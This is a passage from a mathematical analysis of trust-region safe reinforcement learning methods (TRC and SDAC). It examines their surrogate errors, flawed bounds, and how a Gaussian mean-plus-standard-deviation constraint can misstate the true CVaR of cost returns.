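The surrogate for J_S captures only about half of the true change, so it predicts that a lower cost probability worsens the tail from 13.7 to 15.3 and that a higher one makes the variance negative. At the current policy, each percentage point added to the cost probability lowers the formula's predicted value by 2.9 but raises its true value by 1.2. For this agent, an update that follows the surrogate's gradient to reduce risk would raise costs.

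The missing part can also be written as the sum over time steps of 2γᵗG_t × A_C, where G_t is the discounted cost accumulated before step t. So the surrogate undervalues actions that avoid further cost in an episode that already has some, such as leaving a hazard zone after driving into it. If an episode can contain only one cost, the missing part is zero, because G_t is zero until that cost occurs and A_C is zero afterwards.

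This may be why TRC trains well despite the omission. Kim and Oh report the mean and CVaR of violation counts for their simulated tasks, which imply a coefficient of variation of roughly 2 to 4, compared with 0.21 for the agent in the table. An implementer could also add the missing term, since the same data contain G_t and A_C. For the update to 0.11, adding it raises the predicted change in J_S from 10.5 to 20.4, compared with a true change of 21.4.

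### Theorem 1: the second moment

Kim and Oh bound the error of Ĵ_S in terms of the total variation distance. For two distributions over actions, this is half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)|, or the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of actions. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. Theorem 1 is then

J_S(π′) ≤ Ĵ_S(π′) + (2ε_S/(1 − γ²)) × D

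ε_S = (γ²/(1 − γ²)) × m_S + (2γ × max V_C/(1 − γ)) × c̄

where m_S is the largest average of A_S under the new policy in any state and c̄ is the average cost per step when the new policy acts in the old policy's states. The printed definition of m_S lacks an absolute value, which the proof requires. Without it, an update that lowers costs in every state would make m_S negative.

The two parts of ε_S correspond to the two sources of error. For the first, Kim and Oh prove that the total variation distance between the old and new versions of d₂ is at most γ²/(1 − γ²) × D. With γ = 0.99, this is about 49 × D. Total variation distance is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative when D is above about 0.02.

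The second part of ε_S covers the omitted term, using a lemma that bounds the change in V_C in every state by 2 × max V_C × D/(1 − γ). This part does not vanish as the new policy approaches the old one, so the error bound in Theorem 1 is proportional to D. For the update from 0.10 to 0.11, the bound on the error in J_S is about 229, while the actual error is 10.9.

The lemma is false as printed. Its proof replaces the expected cost return after a given action, Q_C(s, a), with the largest V_C. But V_C averages over the policy's actions, and an action the policy rarely takes can have a Q_C far above that average. If an agent never incurred a cost, V_C would be zero everywhere, and the lemma would imply that no other policy incurs a cost either.

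Theorem 1 has the same fault. Suppose an update raises the probability of a cost at each step from 0.0001 to 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.0095, so a trust region with δ = 0.01 permits the update. The theorem as printed limits the new J_S to 1.03, but the true value is 1.50. Replacing max V_C with max Q_C raises the limit to 3.0. A full repair also needs another term proportional to D², because the last step of the proof omits the change in V_C from the error due to shifted states. The repaired bound has the same form with larger constants. The fault is worst when the current policy is nearly free of costs, which is the kind of policy TRC is meant to produce.

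### Theorem 2: the Gaussian formula

Theorem 2 combines the errors in the two moments. Let σ(π′) be the true standard deviation of the new policy's cost return. The theorem is then

J_C(π′) + k × σ(π′) ≤ Ĵ_C(π′) + k × √(Ĵ_S(π′) − Ĵ_C(π′)²) + (2/(1 − γ)) × [ γε_C/(1 − γ) + k × ε_CVaR/((1 + γ) × σ(π′)) ] × D

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage, and ε_CVaR combines the possible errors in J_S and J_C².

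The proof starts from the bound for CPO, which puts J_C(π′) within B = 2γε_C × D/(1 − γ)² of its surrogate. Next come the two standard deviations, which are square roots. For any positive x and y,

√x − √y = (x − y)/(√x + √y)

Kim and Oh take x as the true variance of the new policy and y as the surrogate variance. They drop √y from the denominator, which leaves σ(π′). The numerator contains J_S(π′) − Ĵ_S(π′), which Theorem 1 bounds, and Ĵ_C(π′)² − J_C(π′)². They bound the second term by squaring both sides of J_C(π′) ≥ Ĵ_C(π′) − B.

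Squaring both sides of an inequality is guaranteed to preserve it only if the smaller side is nonnegative. Kim and Oh justify the step by noting that costs are nonnegative. This makes J_C(π′) nonnegative, but the lower bound Ĵ_C(π′) − B can still be negative. In the braking example, ε_C is 0.01 and D is 0.05, so B is 9.9. If the robot's current expected cost return is 10 and the surrogate predicts 9, the lower bound is −0.9. Squaring both sides then gives J_C(π′)² ≥ 0.81, which does not follow because J_C(π′) could be 0.

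The condition often fails when costs are low. With γ = 0.99, Kim and Oh's limit of d = 0.025 caps the CVaR at 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, and a policy that meets this limit has an even lower mean. A simple fix is to drop the −B² that squaring the lower bound adds to the final error term. The inequality then holds whenever the surrogate mean is nonnegative, and the bound is only slightly looser.

Even without these faults, the bound is too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. For the update from 0.10 to 0.09, the right-hand side of Theorem 2 at α = 0.1 is about 209. The true value of the formula is 12.6, and no cost return can exceed 100, the return from incurring a cost at every step forever. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the policies converge, provided σ(π′) does not also go to zero.

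### From the theorem to the algorithm

A cautious algorithm would keep the whole right-hand side of Theorem 2 below the limit. Every update would then satisfy the Gaussian constraint, but the updates would be tiny. Kim and Oh therefore drop the term with D and solve

maximise the reward surrogate subject to Ĵ_C(π′) + k × √(Ĵ_S(π′) − Ĵ_C(π′)²) ≤ d/(1 − γ) and average KL divergence ≤ δ

This removes the guarantee for individual updates, because the left-hand side of the constraint is no longer an upper bound. A policy can solve the problem exactly and still exceed the limit.

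The trust region does not make up for the missing term either, because the subproblem limits only the average KL divergence over visited states. A limit in every state would also limit D, since total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. The braking robot could raise its braking probability from 0.5 to 0.96 in states that make up 1% of its visits and change nothing else. The KL divergence in those states is 0.94, so the average is 0.0094, which is below δ = 0.01, yet D is 0.46. This step does not undermine CPO's bound, which uses only the average divergence, but it does undermine TRC's, whose lemma on V_C uses the maximum over states.

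Kim and Oh then apply CPO's linear and quadratic approximations to the subproblem. The resulting step may violate the original subproblem's constraint and trust region. A line search can detect this, but it uses the same surrogates, so it cannot reveal their errors.

Sometimes no step in the trust region satisfies the linear constraint. Let c be the amount by which the current Gaussian CVaR exceeds the limit, and let b be the gradient of that CVaR. With H as in CPO, the largest decrease the linear approximation allows is √(2δ × bᵀH⁻¹b). If c is larger than that, TRC takes the same kind of recovery step as CPO, with the approximate CVaR in place of the mean cost. Reward may fall during these steps, and Kim and Oh prove no limit on how many the algorithm needs. The step also depends entirely on b. For the agent with a 10% chance of cost, b computed from the surrogates has the wrong sign, so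 the recovery step would raise the agent's costs.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the current policy has J_C = 10 and J_S = 1,000, with α = 0.1. The standard deviation is √(1,000 − 10²) = 30, and the Gaussian formula gives 10 + 1.755 × 30 = 62.65. For a candidate policy, the surrogates predict a change of −1 in J_C and −150 in J_S. The new standard deviation is √(850 − 9²) = 27.73, and the formula gives 9 + 1.755 × 27.73 = 57.67.

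The linear approximation uses the derivatives of the formula at the current policy:

derivative with respect to J_C: 1 − k × J_C/σ = 1 − 1.755 × 10/30 = 0.415

derivative with respect to J_S: k/(2σ) = 1.755/60 = 0.02925

The predicted change is 0.415 × (−1) + 0.02925 × (−150) = −4.80, which gives 57.85. This is 0.18 too high. Linearising the Gaussian formula in J_C and J_S never gives too low a value, because the formula is concave in these two moments and a tangent to a concave function lies on or above it. Any error from this step is therefore conservative. The surrogates also depend nonlinearly on the network's parameters, and linearising that dependence can produce an error in either direction.

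Nearly all of the improvement comes from J_S. The derivative with respect to J_C is small, and positive only because the coefficient of variation, 3, is larger than k. For the agent with a 10% chance of cost, this derivative is 1 − 1.755 × 10/2.127 = −7.3. With the second moment fixed, a higher mean implies a smaller variance, and the effect of the smaller variance outweighs that of the higher mean. The negative derivative does no harm if the prediction for J_S is correct, since a higher mean then normally comes with a higher second moment. If the surrogate captures only half of the rise in J_S, the negative derivative dominates and gives the constraint gradient the wrong sign.

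### Dividing by the standard deviation

The derivative k/(2σ) grows without limit as the standard deviation σ approaches zero. Suppose the surrogate for J_S is off by 0.1. With σ = 30, the linearised CVaR moves by 0.003. With σ = 0.3, it moves by 0.29, about as much as the standard deviation. Dividing by σ would be harmless if every estimation error shrank in step with the costs, but noise and the bias of the networks need not shrink as the agent becomes safer. If no episode in the data has any cost, the estimated variance may be zero, in which case the gradient does not exist.

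Small standard deviations are normal for TRC. At α = 0.125 and a CVaR limit of 2.5, a policy that meets the constraint has a standard deviation of at most 2.5/1.647 ≈ 1.5. Training with a strict limit therefore moves the agent towards the region where the constraint gradient is most sensitive.

The term that Kim and Oh discard has the same weakness, because σ(π′) is in its denominator. For a given D, this error bound can become arbitrarily large as the new policy's costs become more uniform or disappear. An implementer also could not calculate the term, since σ(π′) is the standard deviation of a policy that has not run.

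Rewriting the constraint removes the division from the gradient. For a limit L, the condition J_C + kσ ≤ L holds exactly when J_C ≤ L and

k² × (J_S − J_C²) ≤ (L − J_C)²

Both sides of the inequality have finite derivatives with respect to the two moments, even at zero variance, and stay defined if the estimated variance is negative. This solves the numerical problem, but the estimation problem remains because a negative estimate would make the inequality too easy to satisfy.

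### A bound on the formula, not on the tail

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes a normal distribution only once, where Kim and Oh set CVaR equal to J_C + kσ. The rest of the proof uses only the first two moments, which exist for any bounded cost return. Subject to the corrections above, the theorem therefore bounds the mean plus k standard deviations for any such distribution, but it bounds CVaR only if the cost return is normal.

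The policy in the numerical example could be policy A, whose mean is 10 and whose second moment is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, while the Gaussian formula gives 62.65, so the estimate is about 37 too low before the algorithm takes any step. Theorem 2 holds with equality when the new policy is the same as the old one, so shrinking the trust region to nothing would eliminate the update error but leave this gap unchanged.

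Suppose that the candidate policy also has two outcomes. If the better outcome has a cost of 0, a mean of 9 and a second moment of 850 require the other to have a cost of 94.4 and occur in 9.5% of episodes. The worst tenth of episodes then averages 9/0.1 = 90, while the formula gives 57.67. Under a limit of 60, TRC would accept this policy as safe. More data and smaller steps would bring the prediction closer to 57.67, not to 90. Yang and colleagues warn of this kind of underestimate in the Gaussian version of WCSAC, and their warning applies equally to a trust-region method.

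### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after every update, which is wasteful for a robot. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends TRC with a replay buffer, which stores data from earlier policies. The update now involves the policy μ that produced these data, the current policy π and the candidate π′. The algorithm estimates J_C(π) and J_S(π) from fresh episodes. To predict how they will change, it uses the stored states and the ratio π′(a|s)/μ(a|s), but the advantages are still those of π.

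The error bound in the off-policy paper contains the product D(μ, π′) × D(π, π′), where each D is again the largest total variation distance in any state. If the candidate is close to the current policy, the product is small even when the stored data are fairly old. Kim and Oh turn this into a trust region that adapts to the age of the data:

KL(π‖π′) + δ_old ≤ δ

δ_old = √(K × (δ + K/4)) − K/2, with K = KL(μ‖π)

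With x = KL(π‖π′), the formula is equivalent to √x × (√x + √K) ≤ δ. Up to constant factors, √x bounds the distance from π to π′ by Pinsker's inequality, and √x + √K bounds the distance from μ to π′ by the triangle inequality through π. The condition therefore limits the product in the error bound.

| Divergence K between old data and current policy | Largest permitted update for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
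| 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.00084 |
| 1 | 0.00010 |

Old data can make the updates very small but never stop them altogether. As in TRC, the algorithm uses average KL divergences, which do not limit the largest distance in any state. It also drops the error terms from the objective and the constraint and linearises what remains. If the constraint has no solution, the algorithm minimises only the approximate CVaR.

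The off-policy proof avoids squaring a negative lower bound because it starts from the true J_C(π′), which can't be negative, and adds the possible error before squaring. But it has other gaps. The difference between two standard deviations equals the difference between the corresponding variances divided by the sum of the standard deviations, and Kim and Oh replace that sum with the predicted Gaussian CVaR. This gives a valid upper bound only if the CVaR is no larger than the sum. For the agent with a 10% chance of cost, the sum is about 4.3 and the CVaR is 13.7, so the error bound is about a third of what it should be.

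More basically, the surrogate for J_S still omits the change in V_C. If all stored data come from the current policy, μ equals π and the claimed error is proportional to the square of D. The omitted term is proportional to D, so the claimed bound fails for small enough updates, whatever its constants are. The linear error in the original Theorem 1 is more accurate. For example, if the agent's cost probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1001, the true Gaussian CVaR is 0.041 above the predicted one, while the claimed bound allows a difference of about 0.0014.

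### The constraint in SDAC

The same research group later developed SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic), which handles several cost limits at once. Its critics are distributional, meaning that they learn a whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. One might expect such a method to calculate CVaR directly, but it does not. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, constrain

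E[Z] + k(α) × Std[Z]

where Z is the cost return. This is exactly TRC's Gaussian formula, with the same multiplier. They call it a "mean-std" constraint and no longer present it as the CVaR of a normal distribution. The new name is more accurate, since the expression has a clear meaning for any distribution, but the limit it puts on the tail is the same as before.

The algorithm estimates the two moments differently from TRC. For each state and action, the critic outputs M numbers, called atoms, which represent evenly spaced quantiles of the cost return. The average of the atoms estimates the mean, and the average of their squares estimates the second moment. Because both estimates come from one distribution, the implied variance for a single state and action can't be negative, which TRC's separate networks don't ensure.

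The training targets mix distributions based on different numbers of observed steps, with weights that depend on λ, much as generalized advantage estimation does for single numbers. Kim and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these targets converges to the true return distribution. The proof applies to exact distributions, but a practical critic has a finite number of atoms. With M atoms, the highest atom of a well-fitted critic is the quantile at 1 − 1/(2M), which is the 98th percentile for M = 25. If the cost is 100 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, all 25 atoms are 0, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are also 0, while the true values are 1 and 9.95. More atoms reduce this error, but for any M the critic can miss an outcome with probability below 1/(2M).

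SDAC also computes the surrogates differently, by averaging Q values over actions drawn from the new policy, whereas off-policy TRC multiplies advantages by importance ratios. Kim and colleagues found that SDAC's form learned better in simulated locomotion tasks, and they suggest that the high variance of importance ratios explains the difference. Their printed formula needs a correction because it replaces each advantage with the full Q value without subtracting the state's average, which adds a constant to the surrogate. The constant doesn't affect reward maximisation, but it does affect a constraint, which depends on the surrogate's absolute level. For the agent whose expected cost return is 10, the printed surrogate would give 1,010.

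They also infer from the off-policy bound that the surrogates have the same gradients as the true constraints. This is not generally true for the second moment, because SDAC uses the same surrogate in different notation and so omits the same term. A better critic makes the advantages more accurate but does not restore the missing term.

If no policy in the trust region meets all the limits, SDAC looks for the smallest step that reduces every violated constraint while keeping the others satisfied. If only one constraint is violated, this step has the same direction as TRC's recovery step. Kim and colleagues prove that this procedure takes finitely many steps to reach a policy that satisfies all constraints, if the trust region is small enough and the constraints are smooth and convex in the policy's parameters. Constraints on neural-network policies are generally not convex, so the proof doesn't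 cover the agents in their experiments.

Kim and colleagues concede that the mean-std expression is not a coherent risk measure and may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. Coherence requires that a policy whose cost is never higher than another's must not receive a higher risk value, and the mean-std expression can violate this. At α = 0.1, a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has a risk value of 1, because its standard deviation is zero. A policy with a cost of 1 in half of its episodes and 0 in the others has a risk value of 0.5 + 1.755 × 0.5 = 1.38, although its cost is never higher. Under a limit of 1.2, SDAC would accept the first policy and reject the second, even though the second is better.

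They name a true CVaR constraint as the remedy, estimated with an auxiliary variable that serves as the threshold η in the minimisation formula. They did not adopt it because methods that estimate CVaR this way trained unstably in Kim and Oh's experiments with TRC. The distributional critic does not remove this obstacle, because it describes the cost return of the current policy. A trust-region constraint also requires a prediction for each candidate policy, and the surrogates predict only the two moments.

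## What a mean and a variance can say about a tail

TRC and SDAC both keep μ + k(α) × σ below a limit, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost return. If the cost return isn't normal, the true CVaR can be higher or lower than this sum, but μ and σ bound the difference.

### The largest tail average

Divide the episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest. Let T be the average cost return of the worst group, which is the CVaR, and R the average of the others. The overall mean is μ = αT + (1 − α)R, and therefore

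R − μ = −(α/(1 − α)) × (T − μ)

By the law of total variance, σ² is at least as large as the variance between the two group averages:

σ² ≥ α(T − μ)² + (1 − α)(R − μ)² = (α/(1 − α)) × (T − μ)²

Solving for T gives a bound that holds for any distribution:

CVaR_α ≤ μ + σ × √((1 − α)/α)

The square root is the worst-case multiplier. A distribution reaches the bound only if its costs don't vary within either group, so exactly one distribution does for a given mean, variance and tail mass. Its cost is μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) with probability α, and μ − σ√(α/(1 − α)) otherwise. For μ = 10, σ = 30 and α = 0.1, the two costs are 100 and 0, which gives policy A's distribution.

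| Tail mass α | Gaussian multiplier k(α) | Worst-case multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.647 | 2.646 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 2.063 | 4.359 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 9.950 |

The gap between the two multipliers widens as α falls, because the worst-case multiplier grows roughly like 1/√α and the Gaussian one only like √(2 log(1/α)). A user who lowers α to be more careful about rare disasters therefore relies more on the Gaussian assumption.

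The bound is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, credits El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003) with the version for value at risk, and Chen and colleagues (2011) and Natarajan and colleagues (2010) with the version for CVaR. Both versions have the same multiplier. However, Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* that, for value at risk, a distribution can come arbitrarily close to the bound without reaching it. Policy A shows why, since its value at risk is 0 at α = 0.1 but 100 at any smaller α.

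*Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Scarf's 1958 newsvendor problem as the standard early example of this kind of reasoning. A newsvendor must choose how many papers to order, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For demand X and an order of η, Scarf bounded the expected unmet demand, E[max(X − η, 0)]. The minimisation formula for CVaR contains the same expectation. Substituting Scarf's bound into the formula and minimising over η gives the worst-case multiplier again.

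Knowing that the distribution is symmetric would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. In a symmetric distribution, the lowest fraction α of cost returns lies, on average, as far below the mean as the highest fraction α lies above it. The variance is then at least 2α(T − μ)², so the multiplier can't exceed 1/√(2α) for α up to one half. This bound is 2 at α = 0.125 and 7.07 at α = 0.01, well above the Gaussian values. Zhao and colleagues derive the same multiplier for value at risk, with a three-point distribution as the worst case.

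Symmetry is also implausible for safety costs. A symmetric cost that is never negative can't exceed twice its mean, which keeps its coefficient of variation at or below 1. The violation counts that Kim and Oh report for TRC imply coefficients of roughly 2 to 4.

### What the constraint guarantees for any distribution

The distribution-free bound also gives the constraint a meaning that does not depend on normality. The sum μ + kσ equals the worst-case CVaR at a different tail mass, the one at which √((1 − α*)/α*) = k. Solving for it gives

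α* = 1/(1 + k²)

At TRC's setting of α = 0.125, k is 1.647 and α* is 0.269. If the moments are accurate, a policy that meets the constraint keeps the average cost of its worst 27% of episodes below the limit, whatever the cost distribution. The constraint guarantees the same for the worst 12.5% only if costs are normal or have a milder tail.

Lowering α strengthens this guarantee slowly. At α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, α* is 0.245, 0.190 and 0.123. A user who sets α = 0.01 to cover the worst 1% of cost returns therefore gets a distribution-free guarantee for about the worst 12%.

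The same number, α*, is also an upper bound on the probability that a cost exceeds the limit when a policy meets the constraint. Zhao and colleagues base their bounds on Cantelli's inequality, which states that a cost reaches or exceeds a level x above the mean with probability at most σ²/(σ² + (x − μ)²). At x = μ + kσ, this bound is 1/(1 + k²), which equals α*. If costs are normal, a policy that meets the constraint at α = 0.125 stays under the limit in at least 95% of episodes. If the shape of the cost distribution is unknown, the guaranteed probability at that setting is only 73%. Guaranteeing 95% for every distribution would require a multiplier of k = √19 ≈ 4.36.

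Li generalises the CVaR result to a large class of tail measures, including weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the worst case of any measure in the class is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. TRC's constraint has this form, so it can be justified without assuming a normal distribution, as a cautious limit on a broader part of the tail than its stated CVaR level suggests.

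### Costs that cannot be negative

The distribution-free bound allows any real number as a cost, but in TRC costs are never negative. The worst fraction α contributes α × CVaR to the mean, and the remaining episodes contribute at least zero. Therefore

CVaR_α ≤ μ/α

At α = 0.125, the worst eighth of episodes can't average more than eight times the overall mean, however large the variance is.

Which of the two bounds is tighter depends on the coefficient of variation v = σ/μ. They are equal when v equals the worst-case multiplier, which is 2.646 at α = 0.125. When v is smaller, the bound with the standard deviation is tighter, and the two-point distribution that reaches it is a possible cost return because it has no negative costs. When v is larger, μ/α is tighter, and a different two-point distribution reaches it. In that distribution, the cost is μ/p with probability p = 1/(1 + v²) and 0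 otherwise, which gives mean μ and coefficient of variation v. Since p is smaller than α, all the nonzero cost falls in the tail and the CVaR is μ/α. The smaller of the two bounds is therefore always the best possible given only the mean, the variance and the fact that costs are nonnegative.

This limits how far the Gaussian formula can understate the tail. The ratio of the true CVaR to the formula's value is largest where the two bounds meet. There the true CVaR can reach μ/α, while the formula gives μ × (1 + k × √((1 − α)/α)).

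| Tail mass α | Largest possible ratio of true CVaR to the formula's value | Coefficient of variation above which the formula must overstate CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.49 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 5.13 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 3.63 | 37.1 |

With TRC's CVaR limit of 2.5 and α = 0.125, the true CVaR is at most 3.73 if the constraint is enforced exactly. Many users could accept that margin, or set the limit lower to allow for it. At α = 0.01, the true CVaR could be 3.6 times the limit, which is harder to accept. These figures don't include errors in the estimated moments.

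The last column of the table concerns the opposite error. The formula gives more than the largest possible CVaR when μ + kσ > μ/α, which means

v > (1/α − 1)/k(α)

Beyond this threshold, the formula overstates the tail for every distribution of nonnegative costs. The overstatement has no limit, because the formula keeps growing with σ while the true CVaR can't exceed μ/α. At α = 0.125 and v = 10, the formula gives 17.5 times the mean, while the true CVaR is at most 8 times.

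Kim and Oh report at least one number of this kind. They count violations, divide by the episode length, and compute the CVaR with the Gaussian formula. For WCSAC on their simulated car task, the mean is 0.003 and the CVaR is 0.067, above the limit of 0.025. But with a mean of 0.003, the CVaR can be at most 0.003/0.125 = 0.024, or 0.028 if the mean was rounded down. WCSAC's true CVaR on that task was therefore at most slightly above the limit and may have been below it.

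### Two policies with the same mean and variance

A given mean and variance are compatible with a wide range of tails between the two extremes. Policy B has a cost of 6.98 in 99% of episodes and 308.5 in the remaining 1%. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, the same as policy A's, so the Gaussian formula gives both policies the same value at every α.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Gaussian formula for both |
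|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 100 | 37.1 | 62.65 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 100 | 308.5 | 89.96 |

At α = 0.1, the worst 10% of policy B's episodes are the 1% that have a cost of 308.5 and another 9% that have a cost of 6.98, so their average cost is (0.01 × 308.5 + 0.09 × 6.98)/0.1 = 37.1. The formula's estimate is far too low for policy A and far too high for policy B. At α = 0.01, the estimate is too low for both, and policy B is now the worse of the two, because the order changes at about α = 0.032.

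Making the disaster rarer and more costly lowers the CVaR at α = 0.1 even further. If the disaster has a probability of 0.0001, keeping the mean at 10 and the standard deviation at 30 requires a cost of about 3,010 when it happens and 9.70 otherwise. The CVaR is then 12.7, and it approaches the mean of 10 as the disaster becomes even rarer. Nonnegative costs with this mean and standard deviation can therefore have a true CVaR anywhere above 10 and up to 100, but the formula always gives 62.65.

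With a limit of 65 at α = 0.1, TRC treats policies A and B as equally acceptable and chooses between them on reward alone. If policy A has a slightly higher reward, TRC chooses it, even though the worst tenth of its episodes has almost three times the cost of policy B's. A larger multiplier could exclude policy A, but it would also exclude policy B, because any function of the mean and variance gives the two policies the same value.

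Other information about the costs, such as an upper limit, can distinguish the policies. If no cost return can exceed M, then X² is at most M × X, and the variance is at most μ(M − μ). In Kim and Oh's simulated navigation tasks, the cost per step is below 1, so with γ = 0.99 the cost return stays below 100, and policy B is impossible. With a mean of 10 and a maximum of 100, the standard deviation can't exceed √(10 × 90) = 30, and only policy A reaches that value, so here the mean, standard deviation and maximum determine almost everything about the tail.

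The cap is much higher in Kim and Oh's task with a real Jackal robot. When the robot touches an obstacle, the episode ends and the agent receives an additional cost equal to the number of steps left. A single step can therefore have a cost far above 1, and the earlier the collision, the higher the cost. This probably creates a large gap in cost between ordinary episodes and failures.

Gao and colleagues fix the mean, cap the variance and also assume lower and upper limits on CVaR at a chosen level. An upper limit of 100 on the CVaR at α = 0.01 would rule out policy B, and one of 40 at α = 0.1 would rule out policy A. These limits have to come from observed tails or expert judgment, because TRC's two moments don't provide them.

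### How a lower cost can raise the formula's value

Policies A and B are hard to compare because each is worse at some tail mass. The formula can also rank two policies in the wrong order when one is plainly better. As in the SDAC example, its value at α = 0.1 rises from 1 to 1.38 when a policy that always costs 1 is changed to avoid that cost in half of its episodes. If the policy instead costs 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the formula gives 0.9 + 1.755 × 0.3 = 1.43. This exceeds the largest possible cost, while the true CVaR is still 1.

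More generally, if the cost is 0 in a fraction q of episodes and 1 in the others, the formula gives

1 − q + k × √(q(1 − q))

As q increases from 0, this value rises to 1.51 at q = 0.25 and then falls, returning to 1 only at q = 0.755. If the limit is 1.2, only policies with q below 0.015 or above 0.64 meet it. A trust-region learner that starts at q = 0 and improves in small steps would stop at q = 0.015. If it overshot slightly, an accurate recovery step would move it back towards q = 0, where every episode incurs a cost.

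The reason lies in how much each episode counts. Suppose a fraction p of episodes has cost x, and the policy changes that cost by a small amount e. The mean changes by pe and the standard deviation by p × e × (x − μ)/σ. The formula's value therefore changes by

p × e × (1 + k × (x − μ)/σ)

The expression in parentheses is the weight of these episodes. It increases linearly with x and is negative for any episode whose cost is below μ − σ/k. Lowering the cost of such an episode increases the standard deviation enough to outweigh the drop in the mean. CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to episodes in the worst fraction α and 0 to the others, so it never penalises a low-cost episode when its cost falls further.

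The problem arises even when the cost return is exactly normal. At α = 0.1, the weight is negative for all episodes more than 0.57 standard deviations below the mean, which is 28% of them. Suppose the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the formula correctly gives 13.5. If the agent then learns to avoid all cost in the tenth of episodes with the lowest cost, and the other episodes stay the same, the mean falls to 9.35 but the standard deviation rises to 3.50, and the formula gives 15.5. The true CVaR is still 13.5, but under a limit of 14, TRC would reject the improvement. The formula is correct for the current policy because the cost return is normal, but it reliably predicts the effect of a change only if the distribution stays normal.

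This fault does not arise when costs are mostly low and occasionally high. If the coefficient of variation is above k, then μ − σ/k is negative, and no episode can have a cost below it, so any small reduction in cost lowers the formula's value. Kim and Oh's violation counts imply a coefficient of variation between 2 and 4, which is above their k of 1.647, so the fault probably did not affect their trained agents. It is more likely to affect an agent that incurs similar costs in every episode, as it might early in training.

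Even when all the weights are positive, they can lead the learner to focus on the wrong episodes. For policy A at α = 0.1, the formula gives the costly episodes a weight of 6.3 and the zero-cost ones 0.4, whereas CVaR gives them 10 and 0. Reducing the cost of the bad episodes from 100 to 99 lowers the true CVaR by 1 but the formula's value by only 0.63. For policy B, the formula gives the rare disaster a weight of 18.5, whereas CVaR gives it 10. Reducing its cost by 1 lowers the true CVaR by 0.10 and the formula's value by 0.18. The formula therefore understates the benefit of making policy A's frequent failures milder and overstates the benefit of the same reduction in policy B's rare one.

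### Which coherence properties survive

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. CVaR is coherent. Li lists the properties in terms of losses, which makes them easy to check for μ + kσ.

Translation invariance means that adding a fixed cost to every episode raises the risk by exactly that amount. The formula satisfies this because the mean rises by the fixed cost and the standard deviation stays the same. Under positive homogeneity, doubling every cost doubles the risk. The formula satisfies this too, because the mean and the standard deviation both double.

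Convexity requires that the risk of a weighted average of two costs, taken episode by episode, not exceed the same weighted average of their risks. The formula is convex because the standard deviation of the weighted average is at most the weighted average of the standard deviations, with equality when the costs are perfectly positively correlated. Together with positive homogeneity, this means that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. If a designer limits the formula to 10 for collision costs and 5 for speeding costs, its value for the total cost is therefore at most 15.

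The formula violates only monotonicity, the rule that a cost which is never higher than another must not have a higher risk. Li also lists law invariance, which requires costs with the same distribution to have the same risk. The formula satisfies this too, but it also assigns the same risk to policies A and B, whose cost distributions differ.

Monotonicity fails for every positive multiplier. In the example with costs of 0 and 1, removing the cost from a fraction q of episodes raises the value above 1 whenever q is less than k²/(1 + k²). This threshold is about 75% for k = 1.755 and 90% for the worst-case multiplier of 3. Switching to the distribution-free bound therefore protects against understating the tail but makes monotonicity fail for a wider range of fractions.

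The mean-variance bound is not monotone, even though CVaR is, because it takes the worst case over all distributions with a given mean and variance. Knowing only the mean and variance, we can't tell that one policy never costs more than another. The bound μ/α is monotone because it depends only on the mean, but using it as a constraint is the same as limiting the mean cost to α times the CVaR limit, which CPO can already do.

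## Error by shape: skewed, heavy-tailed, multimodal and mostly zero costs

The Gaussian formula is exact when the cost return is normal. For other shapes it can underestimate or overestimate the CVaR, and the sign of the error often depends on the tail mass α. Below, an error of −10% means the formula's value is 10% lower than the true CVaR.

### Sums of many independent costs

A cost return is most likely to be close to normal if it sums many small, independent costs. Gerber (1971) proved a central limit theorem for discounted sums in *The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue*. If the costs of different steps are independent, share one distribution and have a finite third moment, the centred and rescaled cost return approaches a normal distribution as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

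At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost return varies as much, relative to its mean, as an undiscounted sum of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 199 independent costs, even if the episode lasts much longer. That would be plenty for a Gaussian approximation if the costs were all of similar size, but safety costs are often 0 or 1. Tetteh and Fleming explain that in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the cost of a step is a sum of binary violation signals. If violations are rare, nearly all of the 199 terms are zero.

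Skewness measures the resulting asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for one with a long upper tail. For independent costs, the average cubed deviations add up just as variances do, with weights of γ³ᵗ instead of γ²ᵗ. This gives

skewness of the cost return = skewness of one cost × (1 − γ²)^1.5/(1 − γ³)

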